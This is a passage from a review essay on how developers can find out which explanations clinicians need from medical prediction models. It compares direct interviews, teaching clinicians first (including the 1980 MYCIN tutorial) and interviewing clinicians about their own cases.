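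They also noticed that clinicians taught themselves about AI tools by changing the inputs and watching the output. For an 80-year-old who seemed unusually fit, one clinician would enter an age of 70 to see how a fitter patient might respond to treatment. A developer would want to know about this habit, because the output for a 70-year-old is not necessarily a good estimate for a fit 80-year-old. The habit came to light because the clinician was describing how they used a tool and did not have to predict what they would want from one.

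Recruitment probably influenced what both papers found. The researchers invited 26 clinicians. Eight took part, all of whom had already encountered AI tools at work, while eight declined for lack of time and ten gave no reason. Mingels and colleagues warn that their findings may mainly reflect the views of enthusiasts. Clinicians who are too busy for an interview may also be too busy to read an explanation, so the 18 who did not take part might have asked for something quite different.

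### What hospital projects usually do

Hospital projects seldom ask clinicians before designing a tool, when the answers could matter most. *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support*, a 2025 review by Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, covers 11 projects that developed explainable tools for hospitals and involved health professionals. Interviews and focus groups were the most common methods, and most participants were physicians. Only four of the projects involved health professionals before designing the tool. Two of these held focus groups, one with 21 people and one with seven, and the other two had only two participants each.

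The other seven projects consulted clinicians after they had a prototype or sample explanations to show them. Early consultation may be more common than this suggests, because Van Dort and colleagues note that some teams may have published it separately or not at all, and their search excluded studies done before a system was in development, such as the Toronto interviews. Still, if these projects are typical, most teams do not interview even a dozen clinicians before choosing a model.

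### Hypothetical bias and the why-not mentality

The main objection to direct questions is that people answer them wrongly without noticing. Hypothetical bias is the error people make when they say what they would want in a situation they are not in. Requirements researchers took the term from experimental economics, where subjects often say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real.

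In *On the Pulse of Requirements Elicitation*, a 2024 workshop paper, Deters, Droste and Schneider explain why asking people directly is an especially unreliable way to find out what explanations they need. People typically need an explanation when a program confuses or frustrates them. To name their needs for a system that does not exist yet, they have to predict their own confusion, which the three researchers consider unreasonable to expect. If a developer asks a ward doctor what a readmission score should explain, the doctor has to imagine the screen, a patient whose score looks wrong, and their own reaction. An error at any of these steps produces a wrong answer.

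One remedy is to ask a more concrete question, such as whether the doctor would like to see which inputs raised the score. This takes much less imagination to answer, but most people will say yes. Jakob Droste and colleagues named this tendency the why-not mentality in 2023. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, attribute it to the fact that an explanation on offer seems to have no downside. In practice, an explanation takes time to read, adds to mental load, and can cause stress. The doctor experiences these drawbacks only when using the model on a busy ward, not during the interview.

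When an interviewer asks a more concrete question, the clinician has less to imagine, but the interviewer has already supplied more of the answer. Open questions tend to elicit too little, as in the Norwegian interviews, whereas offering clinicians a list of possible explanations tends to elicit too much. Tonekaboni and colleagues made such offers in the Toronto protocol, asking, for instance, whether clinicians would find it helpful if the model showed which parts of the patient's history had influenced it most. Clinicians may be interested in such a display, but the question made it hard to say no.

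The same difficulty affects the most encouraging number from the German consultancy. None of the nine interviewees mentioned privacy or security unaided, but after seeing the checklist they named three such needs. The list may have reminded them of something they had wondered about, or they may have agreed that privacy sounded important. Obaidi and colleagues describe both biases in their review of earlier work, but the study could not distinguish between them. The same doubt applies to the whole rise from 10.67 to 14.78 needs per person.

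Still, people do not accept everything they are offered. The Toronto clinicians rejected similar patients as an explanation for emergencies, and the Dutch clinicians were divided about pop-up warnings because they already had too many. Outside medicine, *Explainability Needs in Agriculture* (2025) reports a similar division among 40 German dairy farmers. Some wanted full transparency about technical recommendations and data privacy, while others preferred little detail. In both clinical examples, the drawback was easy to see, either lost minutes or one more alert. The why-not mentality is therefore probably weakest when interviewers include the drawback in the question, for instance by asking a ward doctor whether the chart would be worth 20 seconds of a three-minute discussion. None of these studies measured how large either bias is among clinicians, so this remains a guess.

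### Proposed remedies

Asking people about events they remember, rather than situations they have to imagine, reduces hypothetical bias. Droste and colleagues did this when they asked about the last three programs a person had used. Deters and colleagues repeated the approach in late 2024 with 66 people, who described moments when they had needed an explanation, what they had done and how they had felt. The interviewer also does not ask whether people would like a particular explanation. The later survey did include examples of each type of need to jog people's memories, so some influence on the answers remains. In a hospital, the closest equivalent is to ask about risk scores and alarms that clinicians already use. The Toronto interviewers did so when they asked what clinicians do if an existing alert gives unexpected information.

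A different approach is to watch for signs of confusion. From the same 66 people, Deters and colleagues catalogued 17 signs in user behaviour, eight system events, and 14 emotions or physical reactions that may indicate a need for explanation. For example, someone who types a wrong password several times may need help, while a single error is probably a slip. Developers can look for these signs while people try out a prototype. However, the signs come from people's recollections, and the researchers did not test whether software that reacts to them would find real needs.

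The workshop paper tried to detect the need for explanation without asking people. Deters and colleagues had nine people wear a watch that measured signals such as pulse and skin conductance while they worked in Excel on tasks designed to confuse them. Thirteen of the 19 peaks in skin conductance came at moments when the screen recording showed a need for explanation. But the measure picked up only one of the five people who needed an explanation in one task, and four of seven in another. The researchers had also expected people to be confused when asked to create a pivot table without being told what one is, but nobody was. Skin conductance also rises with stress and exercise, which would make it hard to interpret on a ward. In 2026 Obaidi and colleagues still regarded such signals as unreliable. Another option is to let users request explanations while they work and record which ones they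 choose.

One remedy is to keep the interview but have participants ask the questions. Schmude et al. (2024) did this in *Information That Matters*, giving spoken explanations in reply. They studied an algorithm that predicts people's employment prospects and a health wristband for the care of older people. Because participants chose what to ask about, the researchers selected less of the information for them. An answer to one question can also prompt another, much as each version of the Norwegian application made the clinicians think of new questions.

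These remedies suit different stages of a project. Asking about past use works only for clinicians who have used something similar, and watching for confusion requires at least a prototype. For a clinic's first prediction model, the reversed interview is the most practical, because it needs only someone who can answer questions about the planned system. The clinicians still have to know enough to ask the first question and understand the reply.

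## The view that clinicians should first be taught about machine learning

Clinicians who have never used a prediction model may not know that developers build it from the records of past patients, that its predictions can be misleading for people unlike those patients, or that it can give a score without a reason. If interviews fail because clinicians don't know these things, the developers can explain what a model is, how it goes wrong and what kinds of explanation exist, then ask again what the clinicians want explained.

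Teaching clinicians about machine learning first will work only if lack of knowledge is what keeps them from saying which explanations they need, and if a course short enough for a busy hospital changes what they ask for. The Toronto clinicians, who already knew machine-learning tools, had a lot to say, which is consistent with this view. But they were not taught as part of the study, and they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways too. A better test is to question the same people before and after a course, as a Stanford team did in 1980.

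### MYCIN and its rules

The Stanford survey concerned consultation programs, which gave advice about a single patient, much as a specialist does when asked for a second opinion. The best known was Stanford's MYCIN, which advised on infections and antibiotics. It used several hundred if-then rules that its developers had written with medical experts. The doctor typed answers to its questions about the patient, and the program linked rules until it reached a recommendation.

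Every question that MYCIN asked the doctor came from a rule it was applying at that moment, so the program could justify the question by displaying the rule. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by the project's leaders, describes how this feature began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that showed the current rule in programming code. The team then realised that showing the same rule in English would give a doctor a partial reason for the question. Randy Davis later replaced RULE with WHY. By typing WHY repeatedly, a doctor could follow the reasoning up to the overall goal of the consultation, and could use HOW to explore the other branches of the reasoning.

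These explanations were faithful, because they showed the rules the program used, but they were often inadequate. The rules did not include the medical reasons behind them. For example, MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight did not mention that the drug stains growing teeth. The rule was enough to remind an experienced doctor, but a student would have needed the reason. The program also did not use earlier exchanges when it answered a question, and the developers found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew.

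A neural network has no such rules to show, so teachers in 1980 had something much easier to explain than teachers of machine learning do now.

### The Stanford tutorial

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a tutorial that Stanford held in August 1980 for physicians with little or no knowledge of medical computing. The teachers were 15 physicians and computer scientists who were developing consultation programs. They introduced general computing concepts, then presented their own work, their goals and their views on computer-assisted decisions.

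About a month beforehand, the organisers mailed a questionnaire to everyone who registered, and 85 physicians (90% of those registered) returned it. They gave attendees the same questionnaire at the end. For comparison, Teach and Shortliffe sent it to a random sample of 149 physicians on the Stanford faculty or practising nearby, and 61 replied.

The questionnaire listed eight uses of computers, and respondents marked those they would accept. They then rated 17 statements about the likely effects of consultation programs and 15 "demands", or statements about what such programs should be able to do. The ratings ran from −2 to +2. Respondents also reported how much they knew about computing.

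| Attendees' answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of computing concepts | 15.0 | 25.5 |
| Average rating of the 15 demands | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Uses of computers accepted, out of eight | 5.8 | 6.0 |

The chapter describes the knowledge figures as numbers of concepts, but they are probably scores, since the questionnaire had only 22 questions on the subject. Knowledge rose substantially. The demands rose a little, but their order of importance stayed the same. The change in accepted uses could be due to chance, and expectations about the programs' effects did not change significantly. The next table gives some of the ratings by all 146 physicians, including the comparison group.

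| What a consultation program should do | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

The physicians cared most about explanation and did not insist on perfect accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if the advice was good.

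The study has serious gaps as a test of teaching. Only half of the attendees completed the second questionnaire, and they may have been those the tutorial impressed most. The comparison group answered only once, so its answers can be used to compare attendees with other physicians but not to tell whether the ratings would have risen without the tutorial. Teach and Shortliffe attribute the higher demands to new insight into what computers could do. The physicians may instead have given higher ratings because they had just heard 15 researchers describe the abilities they hoped to build.

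In the first round of answers, physicians with more computing knowledge or experience did not make noticeably higher demands (the correlation with knowledge was 0.08). So the physicians did not need to take a course before they could say that they wanted explanations.

### Whether rating a list can show a need

The physicians could easily say so because they only had to rate a statement that Teach and Shortliffe had written. The statement fills three of the five slots in Köhl and colleagues' template (the system, the group and the thing to be explained) but leaves the context and the aspect blank. A physician who rated it +2 might have wanted to see the rule, the studies behind it, or the reasons for not choosing another drug. The Norwegian developers already knew that their system would need some kind of explanation, so they would have learned nothing from this rating.

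A list also cannot reveal a need that its writers have not thought of. The MYCIN group had been working on explanation for years, and *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes the survey as confirming an intuition that the developers had held for almost a decade. They had good reason to include explanation in the list, but its top ranking is weaker evidence than it would be if physicians had raised the subject themselves.

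Still, the physicians gave four of the 15 demands negative average ratings, so we can infer something about their priorities from the order. But they did not have to give up anything, such as speed or a simpler screen, to get an explanation, and most of them had never used such programs on a patient. *Anticipating the Second Decade* sets a much stricter standard for the programs themselves. Developers should show, among other things, that clinicians return to a program when its use is optional, that they follow its advice, and that patients benefit. Shortliffe and Clancey, who wrote the paper, knew of no program that had met the whole standard. They nevertheless named better education of doctors about computers and decision making as one of the two most important tasks for the 1980s.

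### The call for training in the Dutch interviews

People have again called for clinicians to be taught first, this time about machine learning. Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, from general practice, surgery, radiology and other fields, for about 30 minutes each. Before the interview, each clinician received an information sheet that used an invented example to explain feature attribution, counterfactuals and a rule-based glass-box model. The interviewer explained them again before asking for opinions, so the study included a little teaching.

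Most of the clinicians preferred feature attribution because they could take it in at a glance. Some distrusted it for the same reason, and one found such a simple account of a complex decision "not believable". Another question came up about counterfactuals, when one clinician asked why a doctor should look at this particular imaginary patient when there were endless others. That clinician had read a short information sheet, and the question was a good one that researchers who design counterfactual methods also have to answer. About half of the clinicians also said, unprompted, that they wanted to know about the data behind a model and how its developers had tested it.

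Based on their interviews, Röber and colleagues recommend training clinicians before hospitals introduce AI tools, partly because Dutch medical schools had no compulsory classes on the subject. They argue that without this training, clinicians may mistake an attribution for the cause of an illness, or accept a simple explanation because it fits what they already believe. They also fear a split between clinicians who trust the tools too readily and others who refuse to use them.

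These are reasons to train people to use a model safely, but they do not show that training helps people say what they need. The study could not test this because every participant received the same information. The participants were probably also more interested in the subject than most clinicians, as Röber and colleagues acknowledge.

### What clinicians want to know when they first meet a tool

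Research on "onboarding", the introduction users receive before they start working with a tool, gives a better idea of what to teach. In *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides reasons for single predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the model's strengths and limitations, what its developers had designed it to do, and its medical point of view, such as whether it leaned towards milder or more severe grades. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for second opinions.

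Part of the team then wrote training slides to answer such questions. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (2021) reports that writing them changed the developers' understanding of the requirements. Pathologists wanted to know how the model performed on difficult material such as crushed tissue, but the developers could not tell them because nobody had labelled those cases. Knowledge of the model's odd mistakes was scattered among the engineers. Because pathologists could catch false alarms themselves, they minded missed tumours far more, and the team adjusted the model to miss fewer.

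The slides also seem to have helped. Twenty pathologists read them before grading biopsies with and without the model over eight weeks. Pathologists had not been able to tell from accuracy figures when to rely on the model, so the slides included a practical rule. They advised pathologists who hesitated between the mildest grade and the next one to consider the model's opinion carefully if it chose the mildest, because pathologists tend to grade such cases too severely.

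Of the 17 pathologists who gave feedback afterwards, nine mentioned this rule. With the model's help, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly and the other eight 72%. Without it, the figures were 71% and 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact and do not claim that the rule caused the improvement. The pathologists who remembered it may have paid more attention to the model.

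This supports a modified form of the teaching view. The most useful lesson was when this model was likely to be right and the pathologist wrong, and learning it did not require knowing how neural networks work. The developers learned at least as much as the pathologists. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest drafting training materials before the model is finished and watching how users react, which would make the training a way to find out what users need.

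Later interviews support the same view. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students for *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*. Röber and colleagues cite that study and their own as evidence that clinicians want background information such as training data and benchmark results. Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* said trust grows through a targeted introduction, concrete cases and consistent performance.

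### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether training changes which explanations clinicians ask for. The closest studies measured other things:

- In the pilot study in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians received a brief introduction to reading LIME explanations before they used them. The paper credits this preparation for their satisfaction and understanding, but describes no untrained group for comparison.
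- *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* questioned physicians and nurses before and after they worked through cases with explanations. Physicians rated explanations as more important afterwards, whereas nurses' ratings did not change. The participants had seen explanations, not taken a course.
- *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) compared clinicians with and without experience of AI. Both groups tended to choose safety and performance as important, but those without experience chose privacy more often, and those with experience cared more about benefit to patients. The groups may have differed before any of them used AI.

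Researchers could test the effect of teaching with a fairly simple experiment. They could ask a group of clinicians what a planned model should explain, teach a randomly chosen half of them about machine learning, and ask everyone again. No one has done this yet, and the closest to a direct test is the Stanford tutorial, which concerned a different technology.

### What clinicians learn from the AI they already use

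Many clinicians now use AI, at least in the United States. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians who answered the question in January and early February said they used AI for at least one purpose in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes another 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November, more than half of physicians in a survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors that also offers AI tools, said they used AI every day.

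Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises a study of usage records from OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. The service's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and they often asked about fields outside their own specialty.

However, most of this experience is with programs that produce text. In the American Medical Association's survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 28% to summarise patients' charts, but only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Using a chatbot can teach doctors that a fluent answer may be wrong, which is a useful lesson for any AI tool, but not what a score of 0.23 means, how a threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, or why a model may do worse at a hospital whose patients differ from those in its training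 data.

Chatbots may even mislead clinicians about what to expect from a risk model. A chatbot gives a reason in plain language whenever someone asks, but the reason may not describe how the program reached its answer. A doctor who is used to this may ask for a written justification of a risk model's prediction, and a developer could easily supply one that is equally unreliable. Still, such a doctor at least has something to ask for, which the Norwegian clinicians did not. None of these surveys tested whether clinicians who use chatbots understand risk models better than those who don't.

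The American Medical Association found that 73% of physicians had received some training in AI, but only 11% of those described it as "a lot". Of all respondents, 92% were interested in more training.

### Time, attendance and memory

Teaching takes clinicians away from patients. An hour's course for 40 clinicians uses a full working week of their combined time, before anyone knows whether the model will be useful. Physicians' survey answers suggest a less time-consuming way. About half wanted AI training to be part of their training on the patient-record software, 46% wanted it while doing their job, and 39% wanted a practice environment where they could try out the tools. Respondents could choose several options.

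A voluntary course also attracts the wrong people for this purpose. Teach and Shortliffe invited all 149 physicians in their comparison sample to the tutorial, and none registered. The physicians who expected the least from computers were the least likely to attend. A team could avoid this by teaching only the few clinicians it plans to interview, but their answers would then describe what trained clinicians need. If the rest of the ward has not taken the course, the team has recorded the wrong group in its requirement.

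People also forget what they are taught. Eight of the 17 pathologists did not mention the most useful rule on the slides, even though they had received a short summary every week. One pathologist found it hard to absorb the material without seeing how the tools worked in practice.

### The risk of teaching developers' preferences

People who teach clinicians about explanations will naturally present the ones they know and value. MYCIN's WHY command grew out of a programmer's tool for finding faults. The 15 researchers at the Stanford tutorial taught their own perspective, and attendees then raised their demands for the abilities those researchers were working on. In the Dutch interviews, two clinicians noted that they already knew feature attribution and might prefer it for that reason.

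A course can therefore lead clinicians to give clear answers that only repeat what they were taught. In the 2025 pilot with LIME, for example, clinicians who had learned to read the charts were satisfied with them, but clinicians in the same project's workshops said such charts could be confusing and slow to read in a busy clinic. A team that questioned only the first group might conclude that it had found the right explanation.

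The Norwegian developers expected clinicians to ask how the model reached its predictions. If they had given a course, they would probably have taught heat maps and body points, and the clinicians might well have asked for those. Hanne asked to see the relevant part of the video because she was thinking about her own assessment of an infant.

Developers can reduce this risk by teaching what a model gets right and wrong and leaving explanation methods until later. A physiotherapist who knows that the cerebral palsy model mostly misses milder cases can ask what a low score rules out without having heard of a heat map. However, clinicians who do not know about the methods cannot ask for one that would suit them, so developers have to recognise when the model could help answer a question about a patient.

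## The view that clinicians should be asked about their own work

A physiotherapist may not know what a neural network should explain but can describe in detail how to examine an infant. Some researchers therefore interview clinicians without discussing the model, at least at first. They treat clinicians as experts in diagnosis and treatment, and ask them how they reached a judgement about a patient, what made them doubt it and how they defended it to others. The developers then work out which explanations would fit into that reasoning.

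Clinicians who are asked about their own work describe something they have done, which reduces hypothetical bias, and they don't need to be taught machine learning first. The Norwegian case gives this view some support, because Sporsem and colleagues attribute the graph's success to how well it fit the way the clinicians already made decisions. If the developers had asked at the start what the clinicians do when they are unsure about an infant, they might have learned much earlier that the clinicians replay video clips.

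### Interviews about a remembered case

Cognitive task analysis is a group of methods for describing the knowledge and reasoning that experts use in difficult work. One of them, the critical decision method, grew out of research on fire commanders. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, explain that experienced commanders often do not compare options. They recognise the kind of situation they are in, start with the first course of action that seems workable, and find it hard to say afterwards what they based it on. A general question such as "How do you decide?" is therefore unlikely to produce much, so the interviewer asks about one incident in detail:

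1. The expert chooses a real incident, usually from the past three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed.
2. The expert tells the story from beginning to end, with few interruptions.
3. The two of them draw a timeline and mark the points where the expert's view of the situation changed or where a different action was possible.
4. The interviewer returns to each point and asks what the expert noticed, which earlier cases came to mind, what information was missing and what mistake a novice would have made.
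5. The interviewer changes a fact and asks what the expert would have done then.

Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, put such questions to ten specialists in Salt Lake City about a difficult antibiotic case. In the last step they asked, for instance, how the doctor would have responded to a different pathogen. The specialists often watched and waited instead of prescribing, and planned for what might happen next. A doctor who has decided to wait probably wants to know what to watch for, which a list of the inputs that raised a risk score does not show.

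Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the method with 19 neonatal intensive care nurses at three hospitals. The study focused on necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40% of the infants who develop it and whose early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature gut. Militello asked the nurses for a case in which they had rightly suspected the disease, one in which they had wrongly suspected it, and one in which they had missed it.

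The nurses relied on the order and combination of the signs, although nursing textbooks often listed them without separating early from late ones. One or two early bowel signs, such as a growing girth, made the nurses look for signs of infection. Two or more, together with signs of infection such as a change in colour, usually made them call a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard abdomen, meant the infant needed immediate attention. Militello recommended that electronic charts graph changes over time and highlight values outside the expected range. A team building a prediction model for this disease could base an explainability requirement on the same findings, for example that nurses must be able to see which early bowel signs coincide with signs of infection, and how long they have done so.

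The interviews lasted one and a half to two hours each and took roughly 30 to 40 hours of nurses' time in total. Militello found few differences between the most experienced nurses and the newer ones, possibly because even the newer ones had worked as nurses for at least two years. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a beginner would need.

### An invented interview

An invented example about the readmission model can show how an interviewer gets from a story to a requirement. A ward doctor remembers a 78-year-old man with heart failure whom the team had planned to discharge on a Thursday. The doctor kept him until Saturday.

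The interviewer draws the timeline. On Tuesday the man changed from intravenous drugs to tablets. On Thursday morning he was breathing easily, and the doctor thought he could go home. An hour later the doctor looked at his weight chart and changed the plan.

When asked about that moment, the doctor explains that the man had gained a kilogram since Tuesday, which meant fluid was building up again. A new colleague would have compared Thursday's weight with his admission weight and seen an improvement. If his weight had stayed level since Tuesday, the doctor would have sent him home and phoned on Monday. The consultant wanted to free the bed, but the doctor won the argument by showing the chart.

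The doctor looked for changes in the patient since the last change of treatment, and used these changes both to decide and to persuade a colleague. In the template by Köhl and colleagues, this becomes a requirement that ward doctors on the discharge round must be able to see which of these changes raised the readmission score. The doctor never mentioned a model or an explanation. The team inferred the need for one, so it should show the draft requirement to the doctor, who may reject it.

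Interviewers look for hard cases because experts reveal the most about their reasoning in them, but a readmission model scores every patient, and most discharges are routine. A requirement based on one memorable patient may add clutter to the screen for the other 20.

### Thinking aloud

Clinicians who recall a case know how it ended, and may remember their reasoning as tidier than it was. Researchers can reduce this problem by having clinicians think aloud, saying whatever goes through their minds while they work on a case. But people can describe only what they are attending to, so they leave out what they do automatically. A demanding task may also leave them little capacity to talk.

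Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, tried this with ten oncologists at a hospital in Madrid, the intended users of a model that predicts whether lung cancer will return. After the oncologists practised thinking aloud, the researchers showed them a patient's predicted risk of relapse, 61%, and asked what they were thinking. The researchers then added the explanation, a few past patients who had influenced the prediction, and asked again. They finished with a more complicated patient. Each session took 13 to 18 minutes.

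This is a mixture of approaches, because the oncologists saw a model's output. But nobody asked them which explanations they wanted, and they judged the display by how they would assess a patient themselves. Seven of the ten found the past patients confusing. Some thought the model had compared their patient with only two or three others, when it had learned from more than a thousand. One objected that the comparison made no sense because a patient on the screen had received a different operation and treatment. Others wanted to know which characteristics mattered most for relapse, or how a particular treatment would change the risk. The oncologists had already used a breast cancer calculator that compared treatments, so they were partly asking for a tool they knew.

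Anjara and colleagues judged these short sessions more useful than several months of earlier requirements meetings, which had not established how the system should show its accuracy. The comparison is not a fair test of thinking aloud, because only two oncologists had taken part in the earlier meetings and they had no finished display to react to. Any method might have done better with ten doctors and a finished display. All ten also worked in the same department, and most were speaking English instead of Spanish.

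### Following the patient through care in Rotterdam

An interview about one decision covers one moment, but a hospital may want to use a model throughout an illness. A patient-journey map shows the stages a patient goes through, from first symptoms to diagnosis, treatment and follow-up, and what patients and staff do and need at each stage. Developers can go through the map with clinicians and ask them where a prediction would help and what they would need to know at that point.

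In the master's thesis *Clearing the Air*, Oltmans (2023) used such a map at the Erasmus MC hospital in Rotterdam for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors often first suspect heart failure or another lung disease, and the right diagnosis can take years. Untreated patients live three to four years on average, and two drugs slow the decline. Oltmans grouped posts from an online patient forum by topic, built the map from them, and had hospital staff check it in a joint design session.

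Oltmans asked the lung specialists about their own work because they knew too little about explanation methods to judge examples of them. The plan was to let them reveal their needs indirectly, by drawing on their medical expertise. Even so, the interviews included six mock visualisations to help staff think about the forms an explanation could take. Staff also saw a prototype that sorted invented patients' messages into topics and displayed the phrases behind each choice. These prompts make it hard to tell which needs came from the clinicians' work and which from what they were shown. Their use also suggests that talking about their own work was not enough for the clinicians to describe the explanations they needed.

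The work led to a conference paper, *It Is a Moving Process*, in which Corti, Oltmans and colleagues (2024) report on 16 clinicians who treat the disease. They criticise earlier research for treating an explanation as something fixed. They found that what clinicians wanted explained, and which explanations were relevant, changed over the course of care. For example, a doctor making the diagnosis might want to know why the model favours fibrosis over heart failure, and a year later might want to know which measurements point to a faster decline. A team using the template by Köhl and colleagues would then have to fill in the context slot several times, writing a requirement for each stage.

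Corti and colleagues also discuss medical education's role in teaching clinicians about AI, so they do not see asking about clinical work as a replacement for teaching. Oltmans did the research between December 2022 and August 2023, when far fewer doctors used AI, so lung specialists today might need less protection from examples of explanations.

### From one child's case to reusable designs

*Human-centered XAI* (Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues, 2021), from the Dutch research institute TNO and Delft University of Technology, describes the most systematic version of this approach. Developers first study the clinical field and list the information that might matter (domain analysis). They then ask clinicians which of that information an explanation should contain. Finally, they design screens and test them.

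In the first part, the researchers drew 20 pieces of information from the medical literature. In the second, six experienced paediatricians read a realistic invented case about a seven-year-old girl with signs of ADHD. They made a diagnosis and rated how important 18 of the 20 pieces would be for explaining the diagnosis in five situations. In three they were explaining it to a colleague who was neutral, agreed or disagreed, and in two to the girl's mother, who agreed or disagreed. The paediatricians then imagined a computer system that had suggested either ADHD or no abnormality, and rated how important it would be to get each of the 20 pieces from it.

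The table counts the situations in which all the paediatricians who answered rated a piece of information as important or very important:

| Information | Their own explanations (of 5) | The system's explanations (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient information used for the diagnosis | 5 | 2 |
| Evidence for the diagnosis | 4 | 2 |
| Other possible diagnoses | 2 | 2 |
| Certainty of the diagnosis | 1 | 2 |
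| Evidence against the diagnosis | 0 | 2 |
| Information that would increase certainty | 0 | 2 |
| Performance on similar cases | not asked | 2 |

The paediatricians cite the evidence for a diagnosis when they defend it, but they want a computer to show them the evidence against it as well. A team that had asked only how they defend a diagnosis could easily have missed this. The difference makes sense, since doctors who defend a diagnosis want to convince someone, while doctors who receive one are checking it. However, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues call the two sets of answers highly similar, and with six people a single lower rating can remove an item from the count. The difference may also partly reflect the why-not mentality, because giving a mother one more piece of information takes effort and requesting it from an imaginary system takes none.

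The ratings did little to narrow down which information to show. About 80% of the median ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, and at least one paediatrician gave the top rating to every piece of information from the system. The researchers therefore designed screens for all 20 pieces, which they combined into 12 "design patterns". Each pattern includes something the user needs to know, an example screen and, where the choice was not obvious, the reasons for the design. The pattern for evidence for and against a diagnosis uses bars in two colours that point in the same direction, so that users can compare their lengths. Other teams can adopt a pattern without repeating the work, which is an advantage over an interview that produces one requirement for one ward.

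The same six paediatricians then rated the 12 screens, mostly as important and understandable, but one did not understand the screen for trying out different patient data, and another did not understand the table of the system's past performance. All six had expected to need less explanation after working with the system for a while, but nobody could check this because the system did not exist. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues acknowledge that ratings cannot show what effects explanations have, and say the next step is a working prototype.

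### Whether a doctor's reasoning can explain a model

The ward doctor in the invented interview wanted to see which changes in the patient had raised the score. But the readmission model calculated its score of 0.23 from earlier admissions, age and sodium. If weight is not one of its inputs, no explanation method can show that weight gain raised the score. The team now has an accurate account of how the doctor thinks, but also a requirement that the model cannot meet.

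The team could put the weight chart beside the score and label it as information the model does not use. It could also retrain the model with weight changes as an input, which is easier if the interviews take place early. Or it could print "fluid is building up again" under the score. The doctor would probably find this convincing, but it would be a false explanation of the prediction.

For older programs, it made sense to use the expert's reasoning to understand the program's. Klein and MacGregor also used their interviews to develop an expert system for the US Air Force, which needed specialists' knowledge of how structures withstand blast waves. When developers write an expert's rules into a program, as they did for MYCIN, a description of the expert's reasoning also describes much of what the program does. This doesn't follow for a neural network, because developers don't give it the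 doctor's reasons.

Doctors also use evidence that is never entered into a computer. One specialist interviewed by Islam and colleagues found it frightening to have only 20 minutes of data on a feverish patient with resistant bacteria, but was much more comfortable after three days in which such a patient had gone out to smoke and watched television. A model trained on laboratory values and prescriptions has no record of these activities. An explanation that followed this doctor's reasoning would therefore cite evidence the model had not used.

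An explanation could persuade clinicians even if it describes the model poorly. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, clinicians found explanations especially helpful for trusting a model when the listed features agreed with their medical knowledge. The project chose LIME because its output resembles the way clinicians picture explanations, but this resemblance is not evidence that LIME describes the model well. Anjara and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, and suggest that doctors may want a model's workings to agree with their own rules of thumb.

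The danger increases when a team has several explanations to choose from. Different methods can name different factors for the same prediction. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewers showed clinicians in Australia such differing explanations of a correct prediction. A team that chose the most medical-sounding explanation would be selecting for persuasiveness.

Schoonderwoerd and colleagues guard against this in principle. They define an explanation as an accurate approximation of the system's model, and their designers ask AI experts which techniques can extract the required information. But they had no working model, so they could not test whether the screens would be accurate. Their certainty display shows how the wish for familiar language can change the content. The first version gave the probability that the diagnosis was correct, but the researchers found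 that users could mistake 50% for a random guess. They replaced it with a differently calculated measure on a five-step verbal scale, meant to resemble a person saying "My best guess is ADHD, but I'm not quite sure". A paediatrician may read that sentence as a colleague's judgement, although a formula produced it.

Developers therefore have to check separately whether an explanation answers a question that arises in clinical work and whether it accurately describes the model. The Norwegian graph does both, although the clinicians may still have misread it when they pointed to the clenched fist.

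Clinicians' reasoning is least useful as a guide when a model has picked up something they do not know about. The cerebral palsy model may be an example. If it relies on a pattern that no observer has described, an explanation in the physiotherapists' own terms would have to leave out the reason for the score or substitute a familiar one.

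## The view that clinicians should be shown sample explanations

Clinicians who cannot describe the explanation they want may still recognise a useful one, and can often say what is wrong with a poor one. Opticians rely on the same ability when they ask which of two lenses makes the letters sharper, since few people could specify the lenses they need. A team that takes this view shows clinicians several explanations of the same prediction and records which ones they choose, what they misread and what they complain about.

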